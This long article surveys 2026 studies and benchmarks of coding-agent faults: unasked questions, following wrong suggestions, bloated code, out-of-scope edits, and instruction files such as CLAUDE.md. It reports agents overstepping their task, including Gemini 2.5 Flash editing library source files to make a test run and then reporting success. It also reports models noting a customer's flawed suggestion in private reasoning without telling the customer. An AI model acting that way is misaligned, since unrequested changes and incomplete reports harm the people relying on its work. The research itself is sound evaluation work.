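Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University trained an even smaller model, CLARITI, to write questions for another agent before that agent starts coding. They rewarded it for questions that fitted the particular bug, concerned useful kinds of information, weren't already answered in the bug report, and were ones a user could answer. Most people who report a bug can share the error output, for example, but few could say in what order a program's internal components run.

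In a test on 250 bug reports with details removed, the coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without any questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI. With complete reports it fixed 41.6%. The three-bug difference between CLARITI and GPT-5 is effectively a tie, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues dropped the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, slightly more than an agent that asked nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work by cluttering its context, but the experiment is stronger evidence that such questions waste the user's time.

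### Conflicts, tradeoffs and objections

There is much less evidence on the other behaviours in Karpathy's list. Contradictions make up 31% of the blockers in HiL-Bench's software tasks. For example, one task's specification includes an instruction to preserve the attribution in referral links and another line that encourages sanitising the links. But Trinh and colleagues don't give a separate figure for how often agents raised the contradictions. None of these benchmarks scores whether an agent presents tradeoffs, perhaps because there is no single right answer to compare with.

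As for objecting, most research on sycophancy concerns conversation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) points out that earlier studies score what a model says and stop before it acts. Two studies from autumn 2026 examine what coding agents do next.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, added a confident but wrong suggestion to tasks from existing benchmarks, such as "I think you need to update sshd_config" when the fault lies elsewhere. The original task stayed in the prompt, so the agent could still solve it by ignoring the suggestion. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 90% to 75.5% and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 64%. Three Gemini models lost seven or eight points each.

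The effect of the bad advice varied a lot between models and benchmarks. On a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 67.4% to 36%, while Opus 4.8 lost only about six points. On SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with the bad advice than without it. The suggestions were also harder to resist than most programmers' mistaken hunches, because they were written by a language model that could see the correct solution.

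Wu and colleagues examined the cases in which agents had followed the bad advice. Most often, the agent accepted it as fact, which happened in 67% of such cases for Opus 4.8 and 89% for GPT-5.5. Opus expressed doubt but complied anyway in 19%. A general warning about misleading suggestions made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by about 11% with or without it, but the loss disappeared when the warning named the specific suggestion. Programmers can't give such a specific warning because they don't know which of their own suggestions are wrong.

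Running the tests partly protected the agents. Even when the researchers told them to always follow the misleading suggestion, the agents solved 50–61% of the tasks, because failing tests showed them that the suggestion hadn't worked. Running tests wouldn't protect against a mistake like MenuGen's email matching, which passes the obvious test.

The coding results in XYEval don't show whether agents tell the programmer that a diagnosis is wrong. An agent that silently ignores the bad advice and fixes the real bug gets full marks. Wu and colleagues measured this directly only in simulated customer service. There, the Gemini models usually recognised in their private reasoning that the customer's suggestion was flawed or against policy, but in 23–34% of those cases they didn't tell the customer. The same may well happen in coding, but nobody has shown how often.

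The other study tests whether an agent will decline pointless work. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code 60 small Java programs that were already clean. For each program, a simulated user asked ten times in a row for more refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), never saying what to change or why. Across five models, the agents left the code unchanged in 454 of 3,000 requests (15%).

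Standard measures of code quality improved mainly after the first request, but the agents kept editing. On the 50 smallest programs, Opus 4.8 first declined after about three requests on average, while the GPT models tended to continue until the end or close to it. After first declining, however, Opus went on to change nearly seven times as many lines as the original program contained. Agents could be quite firm when they declined. One wrote, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated."

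It's debatable how much of this is sycophancy. A user who asks for refactoring ten times has made it fairly clear that they want some, and the researchers describe their simulated user as "semi-adversarial". An agent that changed the code once and then asked what the user wanted would be more helpful than one that refused. Agents asked for a concrete goal in 61% of the turns where they made no edits.

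The study's most striking figure needs more caution. Jiang and colleagues report that on ten larger programs, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was necessary. They used a keyword search to find those statements. Across the whole experiment, the search flagged roughly 600 turns, and the agent edited code in about 170 of them. The researchers count these 170 turns as search errors when they assess the search's accuracy, but as contradictions by the agent when they assess its behaviour. Some probably are real contradictions, but we can't know how many without reading the turns.

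## Overcomplicated code and code left behind

The Java programs in that experiment were clean to begin with, whereas Karpathy's third complaint was about bloat and dead code in what agents write themselves. In his example, an agent writes 1,000 brittle lines, he asks "umm couldn't you just do this instead?", and the agent replies "of course!" and cuts them to 100.

By the time Karpathy asks for "this", he has read the code, noticed that it is too long and thought of a simpler design, so the agent only has to write it. The example doesn't show that the model could have found that design alone, or why it didn't start there. The agent's instant agreement also isn't evidence that the 100 lines do everything the 1,000 did, since agents in the XYEval tests accepted plenty of bad suggestions.

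In April, Karpathy described a case in which he didn't suggest a specific simplification. He was working on microGPT, a single Python file that trains and runs a small GPT-style model without outside libraries, and he kept telling a model to simplify the code further. "They can't do it," he said. It was an extreme test, because he wanted the simplest program possible. But the two stories together suggest that the agent struggles to find a simplification and can easily write it once it has one.

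### An invented example

Take an imaginary online shop that shows every price in dollars, using a two-line function called `format_price`. The owner asks an agent to show prices in euros to European customers. A slightly longer function would do:

```python
def format_price(amount, currency):
    symbol = {"USD": "$", "EUR": "€"}[currency]
    return f"{symbol}{amount:.2f}"
```

The agent instead writes:

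- a base class, `PriceFormatter`, which requires every formatter to have a `format` method (6 lines)
- two classes built on it, `DollarFormatter` and `EuroFormatter` (16 lines)
- a `FormatterFactory`, which picks the right class for a currency (14 lines)
- a settings file for the number of decimal places, the position of the symbol and the thousands separator, none of which the owner asked to change (12 lines)

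It switches the shop over to the new classes and leaves the old `format_price` where it was, although nothing calls it any more.

Both versions show the same prices and pass the same tests. But a reviewer of the long version has to read 48 new lines instead of 3, and follow the code through the factory, two classes and the settings file to find out how the shop prints €12.50. If the shop later expands to Britain, the short version needs one more entry, `"GBP": "£"`, on an existing line, while the long version needs a new class, a new factory case and a new block of settings.

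The old function doesn't appear in the pull request, because the agent didn't touch it, so the reviewer may well miss it. A year later, somebody searches for the code that formats prices, finds `format_price`, adds support for pounds, and can't work out why the website hasn't changed.

The long version's classes and settings might save work if the shop expanded to forty countries, some of which write 12,50 instead of 12.50. Overcomplication is hard to measure because it depends partly on what the owner asks for next.

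### Comparing agents' fixes with the developers' own

One way around this is to compare an agent's solution with the one the project's developers wrote. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified in the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. For each task the agent solved, they divided the length of its patch, in characters, by that of the developers' patch, and called the agent's patch bloated if the ratio was above 1.5.

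Every model, strong or weak, produced bloated patches for more than 15% of the tasks it solved. A model's success rate was a poor predictor of the length of its patches, and newer models tended to write longer ones.

To find out why, the researchers had two small models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, examine every patch that was longer than the developers' version and choose one or more of five causes. The models labeled only about 10% of these patches "overengineered", which means the patch added architecture that the developers managed without, such as new classes, wrappers, unneeded options and preparations for features nobody had requested. They found "verbose implementation", which means the same fix in more code, in around 60%, and needlessly defensive code, which Karpathy had complained about in October, in 20–30%. Changes outside the task were also common.

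The 10% figure probably understates overengineering in work like Karpathy's. SWE-bench Verified consists of changes to established projects, where most of the architecture already exists, so an agent has less opportunity to invent its own. Wang, Yang and colleagues also removed every newly created file before measuring, to exclude scripts that agents had written for their own use. If the agent in the shop example had put its classes in new files, none of the 48 lines would have been counted.

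Leaving dead code in place can even make a patch look better on this measure, because a patch lists deleted lines as well as added ones and is shorter when the agent doesn't clean up. The measure is also biased in the other direction. The judges' instructions described the developers' patch as "the minimal, optimal solution", so a sensible extra check would count as bloat if the developers hadn't included it.

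### When agents extend their own code

Testing whether extra code gets in the way later takes more than a single fix. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent writes the first version from scratch. At each later checkpoint it gets new requirements and has to extend its own program, with no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe what the program should do, and the agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests.

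In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that has put each language behind a common interface has much less to rewrite than one that has written Python-specific logic all over the program, so the kind of abstraction that was overkill for the shop is useful here.

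The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent routes through a function, so that each extra "if" or loop typically adds one:

mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

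erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 2 and 25 lines each. The big function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Each small one has a mass of 2 × 5 = 10, or 100 for all ten. Erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

That is close to the agents' average of 68%. The average in 473 open-source Python repositories was 34%. Verbosity averaged 44% for the agents and 19% for the repositories. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. People's code deteriorates too. Erosion rose in 53% of the repositories, but by smaller amounts. The comparison is rough because the agents' programs were new, while the repositories included major frameworks with up to 2 million lines.

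Claude Opus 4.7's work on a problem called forge shows how the decline happens. At first, the program's main function had 38 lines and used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had 240 lines and read the options by hand, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

The agent needed a small helper function and didn't write one, which is almost the opposite of a bloated abstraction. In his blog post *agent copy pasta*, Orlanski calls agents "exceptionally lazy" about extending programs and says they don't refactor when they should. Meanwhile, the shop's hierarchy of small, simple classes would have an erosion score of zero. SlopCodeBench therefore supports Karpathy's complaint about bloat much better than his complaint about abstractions. Neither of its scores counts dead code.

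The leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* now includes models from autumn 2026. The first two models below date from the same winter as Karpathy's notes. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program also passes the tests from all earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Effort setting | Checkpoints solved (%) | Erosion (%) | Verbosity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2 | 70 | 43 |
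| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 9.7 | 73 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8 | 49 | 32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3 | 47 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8 | 50 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3 | 70 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3 | 56 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8 | 70 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3 | 75 | 36 |
| Open-source repositories | – | – | 34 | 19 |

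Verbosity has improved a lot, and code from GPT-6 Astra on its extra-high setting is now less verbose than the average for the open-source repositories. Erosion has improved less, and much of the gain disappears at lower effort. At medium effort, Opus 5.5's code is as eroded as Opus 4.5's was. The medium setting cost about a quarter as much per checkpoint ($0.99 compared with $4.17) and solved slightly more checkpoints, so a programmer who only checks whether the program works has little reason to pay for the tidier version.

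### Does training reward only working code?

At Sequoia Capital's event in April 2026, Karpathy was still unhappy with the code agents wrote. Dubach quotes him saying that it worked but was "just really gross", and that looking at it sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack". He called it "very bloaty", with a lot of copy-paste and awkward, brittle abstractions.

Karpathy blamed the way AI companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. For code, the score can come from running tests. The 3-line function and the 48-line hierarchy pass the same tests, so they earn the same reward and training doesn't favor the shorter one. Karpathy said there was probably no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. He saw no fundamental obstacle to improvement, and Boris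 Cherny has also predicted that models will write cleaner code.

If Karpathy is right, a model can be very good at writing working code and much worse at writing good code. Senior SWE-Bench, another benchmark hosted by Snorkel AI, scores the two separately. The basic score excludes taste, while the "tasteful" score also includes a taste judge's verdict and task-specific design preferences. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) compares four models. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score, at 56.8%, and the lowest tasteful score, at 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a basic score of 46.5% and a tasteful score of 29.1%. About 28% of GPT-5.5's working solutions were therefore also tasteful, compared with 63% of Fable 5's.

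In the SlopCodeBench paper, though, GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion and verbosity of all 15 models. A model can apparently avoid duplicated lines and giant functions and still make design choices that a judge dislikes.

Orlanski and colleagues also tested a prompt that asked for clean code from the start and listed habits to avoid. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%. So the model could write much simpler code without anyone suggesting a specific design, which fits the idea that it normally has no incentive to.

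However, it also solved fewer checkpoints, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. Perhaps some of the apparently wasteful code is useful, since an extra check or fallback rarely makes a test fail and occasionally handles a case that a hidden test covers. If so, training on tests would encourage bloat, whereas Karpathy's explanation only requires that training not penalize it. The finding by Wang, Yang and colleagues that success rates and patch length are largely unrelated fits Karpathy's explanation slightly better. But none of these researchers retrained a model with a reward for simplicity, so his explanation is still an educated guess.

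The models' taste can improve quickly. On 30 July, about three weeks after Ehrenberg's comparison, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to the model that had done worst, tied for the highest tasteful score.

### If agents also maintain the code

Some programmers think these problems don't matter much. In the thread that bigwheels started about Karpathy's notes, one commenter wrote, "I don't care about the lines, I care about the output!" A reasonable argument supports this view. Programmers want code to be short and well organised largely because somebody has to understand it before changing it. If agents make the changes from now on and can cope with long, repetitive code, its length might matter very little.

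The best evidence for this view comes from Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the same agent had written in the earlier steps. The task and tests were the same both times, so the difference in results shows how much an agent's earlier code hinders its later work.

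Over 1,996 of these pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The drop came mainly from bugs. In two-thirds of cases, the inherited code already failed a test from an earlier change. When it passed all the tests from earlier changes, and the agent hadn't already solved the next task by accident, agents did about as well as they did with the developers' code. They were an estimated 2.7 points better with their own code, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. The SlopCodeBench prompt results are consistent with this, since GPT-5.5's cleaner code didn't help it solve more checkpoints.

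Three changes isn't many, however, and these were small. For a typical change, the developers altered 17 lines in one file. Bloat that takes months to build up wouldn't show in this experiment.

Over longer periods, duplication could cause problems for agents as well as people. According to *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents that keep adding features to a project nearly always find the relevant code they wrote earlier, but the rate at which they reuse it falls from 83.9% to 69.1%. A bug in duplicated code has to be fixed in every copy, and if an agent misses one, the program will behave differently depending on which copy it runs.

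People also have to keep track of what agents produce. Willison says he can now produce code a hundred times faster but doesn't have the cognitive capacity to keep up with a hundred times as much. Tests can't do all of that work, as the email matching in MenuGen showed, and a person is much more likely to find such a mistake in 100 lines than in 1,000.

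## Changes to code and comments outside the task

Karpathy's last complaint was that agents sometimes "change/remove comments and code they don't like or don't sufficiently understand", even when these have nothing to do with the task. Agents also leave behind old code that they should delete.

Suppose the owner of the imaginary shop asks an agent to add the order number to each payment, so that customers can recognise it on their bank statements. One function charges a card again after a failed payment:

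```python
def retry_payment(order):
    # The bank ignores repeat charges sent within 2 seconds.
    time.sleep(3)
    return bank.charge(order.card, order.total)
```

The agent changes it to:

```python
def retry_payment(order):
    return bank.charge(order.card, order.total, reference=order.number)
```

The task required changing only the last line. The agent also removed the pause and the comment, perhaps because a three-second wait in a payment function looks like a mistake. The shop's tests still pass because they use a fake bank that accepts every charge, but the real bank starts ignoring the retries.

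If the agent had deleted only the comment, the program would have worked as before. But only the comment explained why the program pauses, so the next person or agent who tries to speed up the checkout could easily remove the pause.

A careful reviewer would notice two missing lines in a change this small, but they are much easier to miss in a long diff, the list of added and deleted lines that a reviewer reads. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with a bug in one line. GPT-5.4 fixed it by deleting five lines and adding 60, although a one-line fix passes the same five tests. A reviewer of the longer version has to check all 65 lines for unwanted changes in what the program does.

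*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions and attributes about 10% of the episodes of misalignment between developers and agents to the agent doing more than it was asked. Sometimes the agent took a question about the code as permission to change it. Developers took over the work in 13% of the episodes where the agent overstepped, a higher share than for any other type of problem, probably because undoing the changes is easier than explaining what to put back.

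### When a wider edit is legitimate

An agent often has to edit more than the code it was asked about. If the owner wants to rename `retry_payment`, the agent must also change every file that calls it. If the bank extends its limit to five seconds, the agent should update both the pause and the comment.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) counts an edit outside the functions named in the task as extra unless those functions need it, so imports, helper functions and type definitions that the new code uses are fine. This rule is less useful when the request is vague, since "clean up the payment code" could justify nearly any edit. A bad instruction file can also lead an agent to change code outside the task. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated AGENTS.md in 20 of 80 runs.

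Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, avoid much of this ambiguity by using small tasks with clear boundaries. Their benchmark contains about 7,400 tasks from 115 open-source projects, in three groups:

- Code generation: the researchers remove the body of a function but keep its signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring (the description at the top). The agent has to write the body and leave everything else alone.
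- File management: the agent deletes a file, or moves a function to another file and updates the imports that depend on it.
- System interaction: the agent runs or tests a function, which shouldn't require any changes to the project's existing files.

The benchmark has eleven measures. For the code-level measures, a program compares the function's signature, its docstring and the rest of the file with the original. It also compares the whole body of any function that the agent only has to move. The file-level measures flag files that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked, except temporary files that it removed before finishing. They also check whether the agent read the right files. For the system-level measures, a language model reads the log of the agent's actions and looks for wasted computing resources and unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing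 packages.

### How often agents crossed the boundaries

Do and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in each of three open-source agent frameworks (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), which supply the model's tools and run its loop. They also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, making ten combinations. All four models are older than the ones Karpathy praised in his notes.

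The rates they emphasise, such as 59% for changes to function bodies, are the highest among the ten combinations. The averages are much lower. This table covers the code-generation tasks, of which each combination attempted 600:

| Unrequested change | Highest rate (%) | Average of the ten (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring of the target function | 59.3 | 23.7 | 2.2 |
| Code or imports the agent should have preserved | 21.5 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
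| Signature of the target function | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Other existing files | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New files | 10.3 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The paper calls the first row "Body Change", but the 59% counts only changes to the docstring, because the agent is supposed to write the code in these tasks. The measure is therefore fairly close to Karpathy's complaint about comments. It probably misses ordinary comments like the one about the bank, because the comparison uses a syntax tree, a representation of code that normally leaves such comments out.

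In one task, GPT-5 had to complete the function `fib` in the boto library. The docstring explained that this version "uses the last value". GPT-5 replaced that explanation with a description of what happens when an input is missing. It also changed the signature by setting the default value of the first input, `cv`, to `None` (Python's marker for a missing value) instead of 1. The original returns 4 for `fib(lv=3)`, and GPT-5's version returns 1. Signature changes were rare, but they can break code elsewhere in the project that relies on the old defaults.

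Agents did much worse at moving functions, where the body should normally stay the same. GPT-5 in OpenHands altered the body in 76% of cases. Claude Code's rate for the file-management group was 30%, but half of its tasks were deletions, which leave no body to compare. Claude Code must therefore have altered around 60% of the functions it moved, despite its excellent scores in the table.

A likely reason is that agents move a function by writing it out again, so they can change any line as they go. Some of the changes may have been justified, since a function occasionally needs a different import in its new location. I expect most functions can be moved without such changes, but Do and colleagues don't separate the justified changes from the unjustified ones.

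The worst examples come from tasks that required no edits to the project. When asked to test a function in boto, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed two of the library's source files to get the test to run, then reported success. When asked to run a function in another project, it overwrote a source file with dummy content and later deleted the file during cleanup.

Claude Code left unrequested files in 79% of the system tasks, the highest rate of all, though a stray test script is easy to delete. The rates for changes to the computer's setup, which reached 53%, are less reliable. The language model that judged these changes agreed with human annotators 92.5% of the time, but the changes were so rare in the sample that agreement by chance would have been at least as high.

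### Written rules and narrower tools

Do and colleagues first tried to prevent these violations by adding twelve rules to the prompt, including one to change only the target and leave the rest of the file intact. They tested the rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash in smolagents and OpenHands.

The rules made results worse in several categories. In OpenHands, the rate of docstring changes in code-generation tasks rose from 20% to 30%. The rate at which agents failed to complete the task also rose, from 32% to 44% in smolagents and from 40% to 47% in OpenHands. Some categories improved, such as unrequested changes to existing files, which fell from 15% to 11% in OpenHands. The average across all eleven measures changed little, from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands.

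The researchers think the rules required precise edits from agents that had only general-purpose editing tools. That may be right, but written instructions worked much better in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who asked models to repair short functions. When they added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the models made smaller edits in all 50 settings tested, and excess editing fell by about a third on average. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose slightly. These models only had to return one corrected function, without handling files or tools, and they received one short request instead of twelve rules. Either difference could explain the better result.

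Code-Kit, Do and colleagues' remedy, gives agents five narrow tools. One replaces the body of a named function and keeps its docstring, so the agent can't reword the docstring by accident. The others remove a function, copy one out with notes on what it depends on, find the files that refer to it, and list a file's local imports. A second language model picks the tools and written rules that suit each task. This selection matters because agents in smolagents failed 53% of the tasks when they had all five tools at once.

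With Code-Kit, the average across the eleven measures fell to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. The two frameworks differed most clearly in the file-management tasks. The share of these tasks in which the agent altered a function body fell from 21.5% to 0.5% in smolagents, but only from 27% to 24% in OpenHands. Agents in OpenHands still had the general file editor and the command line, so they could bypass the narrow tools. A programmer who installs such tools should therefore probably remove or restrict the general ones, though that would be awkward for larger tasks that need them.

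Training can also reduce unnecessary edits. Zhu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to repair functions. Rewarding it only for passing tests produced working but bulky repairs. Adding a penalty for unnecessary edits cut excess editing by about three quarters and raised the share of repairs that passed from 73.5% to 78.2%. This supports Karpathy's suggestion that models write bloated code because training doesn't reward anything better. But the model was small and repaired single functions, so the result may not carry over to large projects.

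### Extra edits by newer models

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They took 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified, undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in the newer agents' patches were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' patches. The three Gemini Flash models left significantly more unneeded code than the developers, and eleven of the other models left significantly less.

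However, the tests don't cover everything. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it made the program behave more like the developers' version, the rates became 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. This comparison favors the developers because their own patch is the standard, so the true difference is unclear. Of the unneeded blocks the researchers could check, 89% changed what the program did.

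Changes to comments, docstrings and formatting made up only 5% of the extra edits, or roughly one block for every seven patches. Most of the extra edits were new tests, which a reviewer may well want. This suggests that the problem with comments Karpathy complained about is now fairly small, but the method would miss some cases because it treats neighbouring changed lines as one block. In the shop example, the deleted comment, the deleted pause and the new order number would form a single block, all of which would count as needed if a test checked the order number.

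Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself. Only 4% was left over from debugging, so cleaning up after debugging would remove very little of it. Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify every change in their finished patches and drop any they couldn't justify. The models found only about a third of the unneeded code, and a third of what they dropped was needed. Automatically removing blocks that the available tests didn't require eliminated two-thirds of the unneeded code, but 11% of the resulting patches no longer solved the task.

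All of those tasks contained something to fix. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three Claude models were told to review five pull requests that were already correct and fix any problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits in 16 of its 25 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 runs and removed the new feature in the other five. Five pull requests is a small sample, and a request to "review and fix" implies that something is wrong. But when the same models could use an automatic checker, which found no problems, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

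## Why written instructions did not remove the faults

The faults persisted even though Karpathy had told the agent in CLAUDE.md to avoid them. He didn't publish his instructions, so we can't tell whether written instructions can't remove the faults or his were poorly worded. Several later studies help to distinguish between these explanations.

### How the file reaches the model

When a programmer gives Claude Code a task, roughly this happens:

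1. Claude Code looks for a CLAUDE.md in the project folder and the folders above it, and for a personal one that covers all the user's projects. Recent versions read AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md, as *Cortex* (2026) notes.
2. It puts the contents into a user message directly after the system prompt, which holds Anthropic's own standing instructions.
3. The model receives the system prompt, the file and the task as one long text, and writes its next step, such as a request to edit a file.
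4. Claude Code carries out the edit, if the user's permission settings allow it.

No step checks an edit against the rules in the instruction file. A line such as "don't delete comments" makes a deletion less likely but can't prevent it. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that strict compliance isn't guaranteed. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* reports that Claude Code introduces the file to the model with the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written", but nothing enforces that instruction either.

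For rules that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends a hook. This is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as before each edit, regardless of the model's output. The owner of the imaginary shop could use one to block all edits to the payment code. That would have preserved the three-second pause in `retry_payment`, but it would also have blocked the order number change the owner wanted. Hooks work well when a simple program can check the rule. No such program can check whether an agent has made a wrong assumption about customers' email addresses, so a rule against wrong assumptions has to go in the instruction file and depend on the model.

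### The four rules based on Karpathy's post

The best-known attempt to write such rules is a 65-line CLAUDE.md that the developer Forrest Chang derived from Karpathy's post. Its GitHub page, Multica's *Karpathy-Inspired Claude Code Guidelines*, matches each rule to the problems it is meant to address:

| Rule | What it asks for | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Think Before Coding | State assumptions, ask when uncertain, present alternatives, object when a simpler approach exists | Wrong assumptions, hidden confusion, missing tradeoffs |
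| Simplicity First | No unrequested features or options, no abstractions for code used once | Overcomplicated code and bloated abstractions |
| Surgical Changes | Leave neighbouring code, comments and formatting alone, and match the existing style | Changes outside the task |
| Goal-Driven Execution | Turn the task into checks, such as tests, and work until they pass | Vague goals |

The fourth rule comes from the advice in Karpathy's post to give agents success criteria, rather than from his list of faults. Under the third rule, which covers dead code, an agent should remove anything its own change has made unused, and mention older dead code without deleting it. In the shop example, the agent should therefore have deleted the old `format_price`.

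Chang created the repository on 27 January 2026, the day after the post, and it had 226,645 stars on 30 October, according to Agentpedia (2026). Karpathy neither wrote nor endorsed it. A star is closer to a bookmark than a review, and people can give one without using the file. The repository includes no test results.

Some people who installed the rules may not have been using them. The GitHub page recommends a plugin, which supplies the rules as a "skill". Claude Code always loads a skill's short description but loads the full text only when the skill is invoked. Codeminer42's *Stop putting best practices in skills* reports that the model never opened comparable skills by itself on single-prompt tasks, though Codeminer42 did not test Chang's rules. Copying the rules into CLAUDE.md avoids the problem.

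### Do the four rules work?

In an article on X, *Karpathy's 4 CLAUDE.md rules cut Claude mistakes from 41% to 11%*, Mnilax (2026) reports that 41% of tasks needed correction without the rules, 11% with Chang's four, and 3% with a twelve-rule version that Mnilax wrote and was promoting. The popular claim that Chang's file cuts Claude's mistakes from 41% to 3% wrongly uses the figure for the twelve-rule version.

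Even the 11% figure is doubtful. The article describes 50 tasks across 30 codebases over six weeks, but it doesn't link to the tasks or the results, and Mnilax decided what counted as a mistake. Its figures are also inconsistent. It says the four rules "close ~40% of the failure modes", but a fall from 41% to 11% would remove 73% of the mistakes. Elsewhere, it says the rules bring mistakes below 3% on tasks that suit them.

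*Karpathy skills on OpenClaw* (Zhenylenko, 2026) reports a better test. Zhenylenko works for Augment Code, which makes the coding agent Auggie. He had Auggie, Claude Code and Codex attempt 40 medium-sized changes to the OpenClaw project, with and without a version of the four rules at the top of the project's AGENTS.md. Each agent attempted every change six times with the rules and six times without them, and a language model scored the results from −1 to 1.

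The average quality score didn't change for Auggie or Codex, and fell by 0.07 for Claude Code. The rules did make the agents 3–10% cheaper to run, mostly because they searched and read fewer files. All three also wrote fewer unrequested documents. Claude Code touched about 5% fewer files per task, and its scores for correctness and completeness fell. It may have over-applied the advice to leave things alone.

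Augment sells a competitor to Claude Code and Codex, but this matters less than it would in a ranking because the test compares each agent with itself. A bigger limitation is that the scores barely cover some of Karpathy's complaints. None of them measures whether the agent asked a question or stated an assumption, and needless abstractions would probably count only under "best practices". The project's AGENTS.md was also already about 18,000 characters long, so the four rules added to plenty of existing advice. The rules did help a little with unrequested documents.

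### How often agents follow a simple rule

If an agent keeps overcomplicating code despite Chang's file, it may be ignoring the rule, or it may be trying to follow it but misjudging what is simple. To measure ignored rules separately, researchers use rules that require no judgement to follow.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. No agent writes that by chance, and without the instruction none did, in 1,669 functions. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions in May's study, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied four features of the instruction files:

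- Length: with 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, the agent marked 60%, 65%, 68% and 64% of the functions.
- Position of the rule: the rate stayed between 62% and 68% from the top of the file to the bottom.
- Number of files: it was 68% with one file, 68% with two and 62% with four.
- Contradiction: it was 64% whether or not a second file told the agent to keep such comments out of functions.

None of these differences was statistically detectable. Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, but McMillan found no sign of this up to 500 lines. The experiment measured only one rule, so the result might not hold for a file with dozens of rules that all apply to the same edit.

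The task made a much bigger difference. Compliance was 83–84% on two tasks that needed only about one function each, and 45% when the agent had to reorganise an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, so an agent that started at 80% would be at about 69% ten functions later.

The decline was uneven. When the agent built a dashboard, its compliance on component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but its compliance on page and layout files stayed high. On another large task, compliance didn't decline overall. The agent therefore didn't simply forget the instruction file as the session went on. McMillan also noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 5.6%.

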